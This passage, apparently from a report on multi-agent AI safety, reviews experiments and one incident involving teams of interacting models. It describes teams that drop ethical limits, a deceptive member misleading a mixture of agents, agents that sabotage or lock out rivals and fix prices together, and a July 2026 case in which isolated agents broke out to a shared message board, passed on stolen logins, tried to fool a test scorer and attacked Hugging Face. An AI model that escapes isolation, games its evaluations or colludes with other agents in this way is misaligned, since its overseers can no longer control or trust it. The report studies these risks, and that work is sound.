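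The argument for silent coordination rests on the assumptions that capable systems reason alike about strategy, treat their own choices as evidence about others' choices, and gain more from a joint deception than from anything people offer. It would be weaker if isolated models rarely matched each other's choices even when rewarded for matching, and got no better at it as they became more capable. It would also be weaker if critics consistently reported problems when joint silence would have earned them a higher reward.

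Negative results would be weaker evidence than positive ones, because a model that recognised a test could report honestly and behave differently later. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* recommends separate studies of whether models can coordinate and whether they tend to. Its author plans to propose a project on "model organisms of collusion", models that are very good at coordinating, to see which safeguards stop them. To measure the ability alone, researchers could ask two isolated models to pick the same one of ten unfamiliar symbols. Independent random choices would match 10 per cent of the time. A much higher rate would show that the models can coordinate without messages, though they might still choose to report each other.

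## Experiments and incidents with teams of interacting models

Researchers have measured how interacting models behave in simulated companies, guessing games and question-answering systems. There was also an unplanned case in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company together.

### How a team differs from a vote

Suppose a company wants to know whether to open a second warehouse. In a voting ensemble, five models would each use the same documents to reach a verdict, and then vote. In an agent team, one member might look up rents, another might forecast sales, and a third might write the report from their findings. Each agent gets its role from written instructions. It also keeps a memory of earlier messages, so a mistake on the first day can affect everything it does afterwards.

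An engineer can estimate how often a voting ensemble will fail by measuring its members' error rates and how far their errors overlap. This doesn't work for a team of interacting models, because what each member does depends on the messages it receives. A model that refuses a harmful request from a user may still help when another agent asks it for one harmless-looking part. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

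### A simulated consultancy and software team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained to follow ethical rules still follow them in a team. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The main experiments compared a single agent with a team and used Claude Opus 4.1 for every agent, so a difference in results could not come from using different models.

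In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. Shen and colleagues based each of these tasks on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the team, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal.

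A language model gave each proposal a business score and an ethics score. The business score came from a rubric for consulting competitions, with six parts that included innovation, cost savings and how easily the client could act on the plan. Shen and colleagues adapted the eight parts of the ethics score, including discrimination, cruelty and personal freedom, from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The ethics score therefore measures how well a proposal follows Anthropic's own rules, not whether it is ethical in a wider sense. The researchers rescaled both scores from a range of 1 to 7 to a range of 0 to 1.

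In the two software tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among several coders, who had to approve one another's work. One job was to build a news recommender that picks the 50 most-viewed articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. Its ethics score depended on how much misinformation it recommended. The other was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score depended on the share of sepsis cases the program missed. For both tasks, the scores came from running the finished programs on new data, so they didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

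On average, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. One of the widest gaps was in a task about a bank that wanted 25 per cent more profit from consumer lending. The request mentioned that the most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who paid more late fees and refinanced more often. Shen and colleagues' blog post about the study gives these scores:

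| | Business | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Team | 0.8 | 0.35 |

The single agent refused to target these customers and suggested programmes to improve borrowers' finances. The team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans that would refinance automatically after 18 months. It also planned the paperwork the bank would need to defend these loans to regulators.

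Refusals explain only about a fifth of the ethics gap between single agents and teams. A refusal gets a perfect ethics score, and single agents refused more often, but when Shen and colleagues left out every refusal, the single agents' lead on the original scale fell only from 2.92 points to 2.27. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team. These raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language model gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics, but their ratings make it unlikely that the difference is an artifact of the automated judge.

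### Divided responsibility and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why the teams behaved differently. One explanation is that dividing the task also divided responsibility for its effects. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did the job and passed on the result. A single agent working alone handled the whole problem and almost always discussed the ethics.

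The code for the news recommenders shows the same pattern. Of 50 single agents, 30 combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

The other explanation is that objections didn't reach the final proposal. Agents that were busy with their own tasks ignored emails about ethics, then left the senders out of later emails. If an agent refused to take part, the rest carried on without it. Suppose each of five agents would independently refuse a task half the time. A team that can work around refusals would stop only when all five refuse, about 3 per cent of the time. Under a unanimity rule, like those in the consensus algorithms, the team would stop about 97 per cent of the time.

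Review by other agents didn't solve the problem. In one run, a coder proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and sent it to another coder for approval. The second coder had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests before approving the work. Shen and colleagues also tried adding simple review steps, but these didn't close the gap.

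These explanations fit the messages, but reading messages can't establish causes. A stronger test would be to give every agent the full brief and measure whether the gap shrinks. The teams pursued the profit the client asked for and didn't acquire a goal of their own, but they applied fewer of the limits that the same model applied when it worked alone.

### The model mattered more than the structure

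Most of the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents disappeared when Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams scored below single agents.

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On news recommendation, the newer model raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, 0.213. Teams still scored lower than single agents of the same model, but a team of the newer model scored higher than a single agent of the older one. An operator who wants to limit misinformation would therefore choose the newer team over the older single agent. The averages for Opus 4.5 don't show that its teams occasionally produced proposals with very low ethics scores on two of the consultancy tasks, about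 a car factory and an election.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap, but this is not very reassuring. Single agents running GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, so a team's score had little room to fall. Teams running GPT-5-mini did badly on the business goals, partly because the agents failed to send emails in the right format.

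Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies at random, with 3 to 16 agents and various chains of command, and found that the structure of the team made little difference. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics did matter. Adding even a few to an otherwise well-behaved team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain for the client. So a company can't expect to fix a badly behaved team by reorganising it, and it needs to repeat its safety tests whenever it changes the underlying model.

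### One deceptive member in a layered mixture

Shen and colleagues' agents had no reason to mislead one another. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) examines what happens when one member of a team misleads the others. The study used a mixture of agents, which, despite its name, has little in common with the mixture-of-experts networks described earlier. Three language models answer a question, three more read those answers and write new ones, and a final model uses the second set to write the system's answer.

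On a test of general questions, a judge compared the system's answers with those of a version of GPT-4, and the system won 49.2 per cent of the comparisons after a correction for length. When one of the other six models was instructed to argue for the opposite conclusion, the figure fell to 37.9 per cent, which cancelled the whole benefit of using several models.

The worst result came from multiple-choice questions about long stories. The final model had no access to the story, and each of the other six had only part of it.

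| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Final model alone | 37.9% |
| With six honest models | 92.8% |
| With five honest models and one deceptive one | 44.3% |

The deceptive model was in the second layer with two honest ones. It would have lost a majority vote if both honest models had been right. But the final model reads the arguments instead of counting votes, so a persuasive false argument can outweigh two true ones.

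Deceptive models that only argued for a wrong answer did less harm than those that also attacked the right one. When three of the six models were deceptive, they did less harm in the second layer than in the first, as long as they read the honest answers from the first layer. Those answers seem to have made it harder for them to write something misleading. When Wolf and colleagues told them to ignore the first layer, they did more harm in the second.

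Larger final models resisted deception better, although a model with 405 billion parameters was only slightly better than one with 70 billion. Wolf and colleagues also tried several defences, based partly on the procedure Venice used to elect its doge, and recovered most of the lost performance. Because the deceptive models were instructed to deceive, the results show how much harm a deceptive member can do but not how often one would arise without such instructions.

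Some newer models are less easily misled by other agents. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to choose routes using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 0.62 for agents using Claude Sonnet models but stayed near 0.85 for those using the more capable Claude Mythos 5.

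### Testing for coordination

A team can look coordinated when its members are only reacting to the same events. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed statistical tests to distinguish this from real coordination and tried them on a guessing game. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages or see one another's guesses, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so to reach a target of 53, some agents have to guess differently from the others.

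One of the tests asks whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do. Write I(a; b) for the mutual information between a and b, meaning how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, measured in bits. If V is the group's error, the score is

I(V now; V next) − the sum of I(member's guess now; V next) over all members

Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and V records whether the coins match. If V stays the same in the next round, knowing V now gives one bit of information about the next V, but knowing either coin alone gives none. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 because the information comes only from the two coins together. If ten agents make identical guesses and each guess reveals V completely, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out coordination, and Riedl also used other tests. He compared the scores with those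 from shuffled data, in which any real coordination between agents would be lost.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, divided equally among three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. With all three, the pooled results showed more structure than the individual guesses could explain. But when groups were tested separately, only about 3.5 per cent showed such structure at the 5 per cent significance level, which is no more than chance would produce.

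The instruction to think about others changed the agents' behaviour the most. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than chance only in groups given this instruction, and the agents in those groups also settled into more distinct roles. But the three kinds of group solved the game about equally often. Neither complementary behaviour nor alignment between the agents predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better.

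This kind of structure isn't evidence of a goal. The agents' instructions set the target, and Riedl points out that similar patterns appear in very simple systems, such as models of contagion. The tests also used only small samples of behaviour from a single game. They could still be useful for safety, because they can help show whether a team's members, considered individually, account for its behaviour. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes requiring them for any claim that a team is more than the sum of its parts.

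### When groups do worse than their members

In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents were less accurate than a single agent with the same information. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than choosing at random. The agents either kept their private facts to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

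Instructions that are harmless separately can also lead to conflict. Anthropic assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage the others' work. In 98 per cent of 120 runs, the Mythos 5 agents eventually agreed on a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. As in Shen and colleagues' experiments, the result depended heavily on the model. But Mythos agents also often locked out their rivals before agreeing on a truce, so greater ability did not always mean gentler behaviour.

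Some results bear on whether models can coordinate without messages. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first piece of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen any name. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same product for profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too. However, matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with the same costs would also reach the same price if they competed hard. Prices well above cost would be better evidence.

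### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could find and use security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

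The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They asked for help, shared notes and tools, passed on stolen login details, and above all exchanged ideas for cheating on the test. Some became coordinators. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing in order to learn something useful to the rest.

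METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, a flaw that the test's designers estimate affects 30 to 40 per cent of its targets. The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes that would count as success. But they were convinced that the scorer would also read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the check. Their message board had helped them a great deal, but it hadn't corrected this shared mistake.

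The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and because they generally tended to help other agents. Shen and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their consultancy, where agents added warnings to one another's unethical proposals instead of rejecting them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

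This one incident can't show that combining the agents caused the behaviour, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without the board. Many of them found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat. If 4 per cent of 30,000 agents would look for a way to cheat whatever happened, and only those agents found the board, all 1,200 agents on it would be cheats even if the board had no influence on them.

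There is better evidence that the board spread this particular attack. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the active agents to over 90 per cent soon after agents posted their first major successes. But the hundreds of decisions to take part weren't independent, because about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Copies that read the same message often respond in the same way, so a tendency in one model could account for most of the participants.

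OpenAI's training and test conditions may also have contributed. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the protections on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. A team of different models, with ordinary safeguards and tasks they could complete, might have behaved differently.

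The agents probably became more capable by working together. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would not have reached some of the group's milestones, even if it ran for a very long time, but says it is hard to judge how difficult those milestones were. In Anthropic's closest comparison, a team of 45 agents found 266 security flaws in a set of programs, while agents working separately found 21. But the team also used about four times as much computation and could search more of the code. In the parts that both groups searched, they needed about the same amount of computation per flaw.

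METR's account also has limits. Its investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis but couldn't rule this out, and found that it had described at least one malicious act too charitably.

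A developer could test what combining agents contributes by randomly assigning the same tasks to isolated agents and to agents with a shared message board, inside a secure simulation. Some groups would contain copies of one model, and others would contain models from several developers. If isolated agents attempted attacks just as often but succeeded less, the board would mainly have added capability. If they rarely attempted attacks, the messages would be the more likely cause of the attempts by agents with the board.
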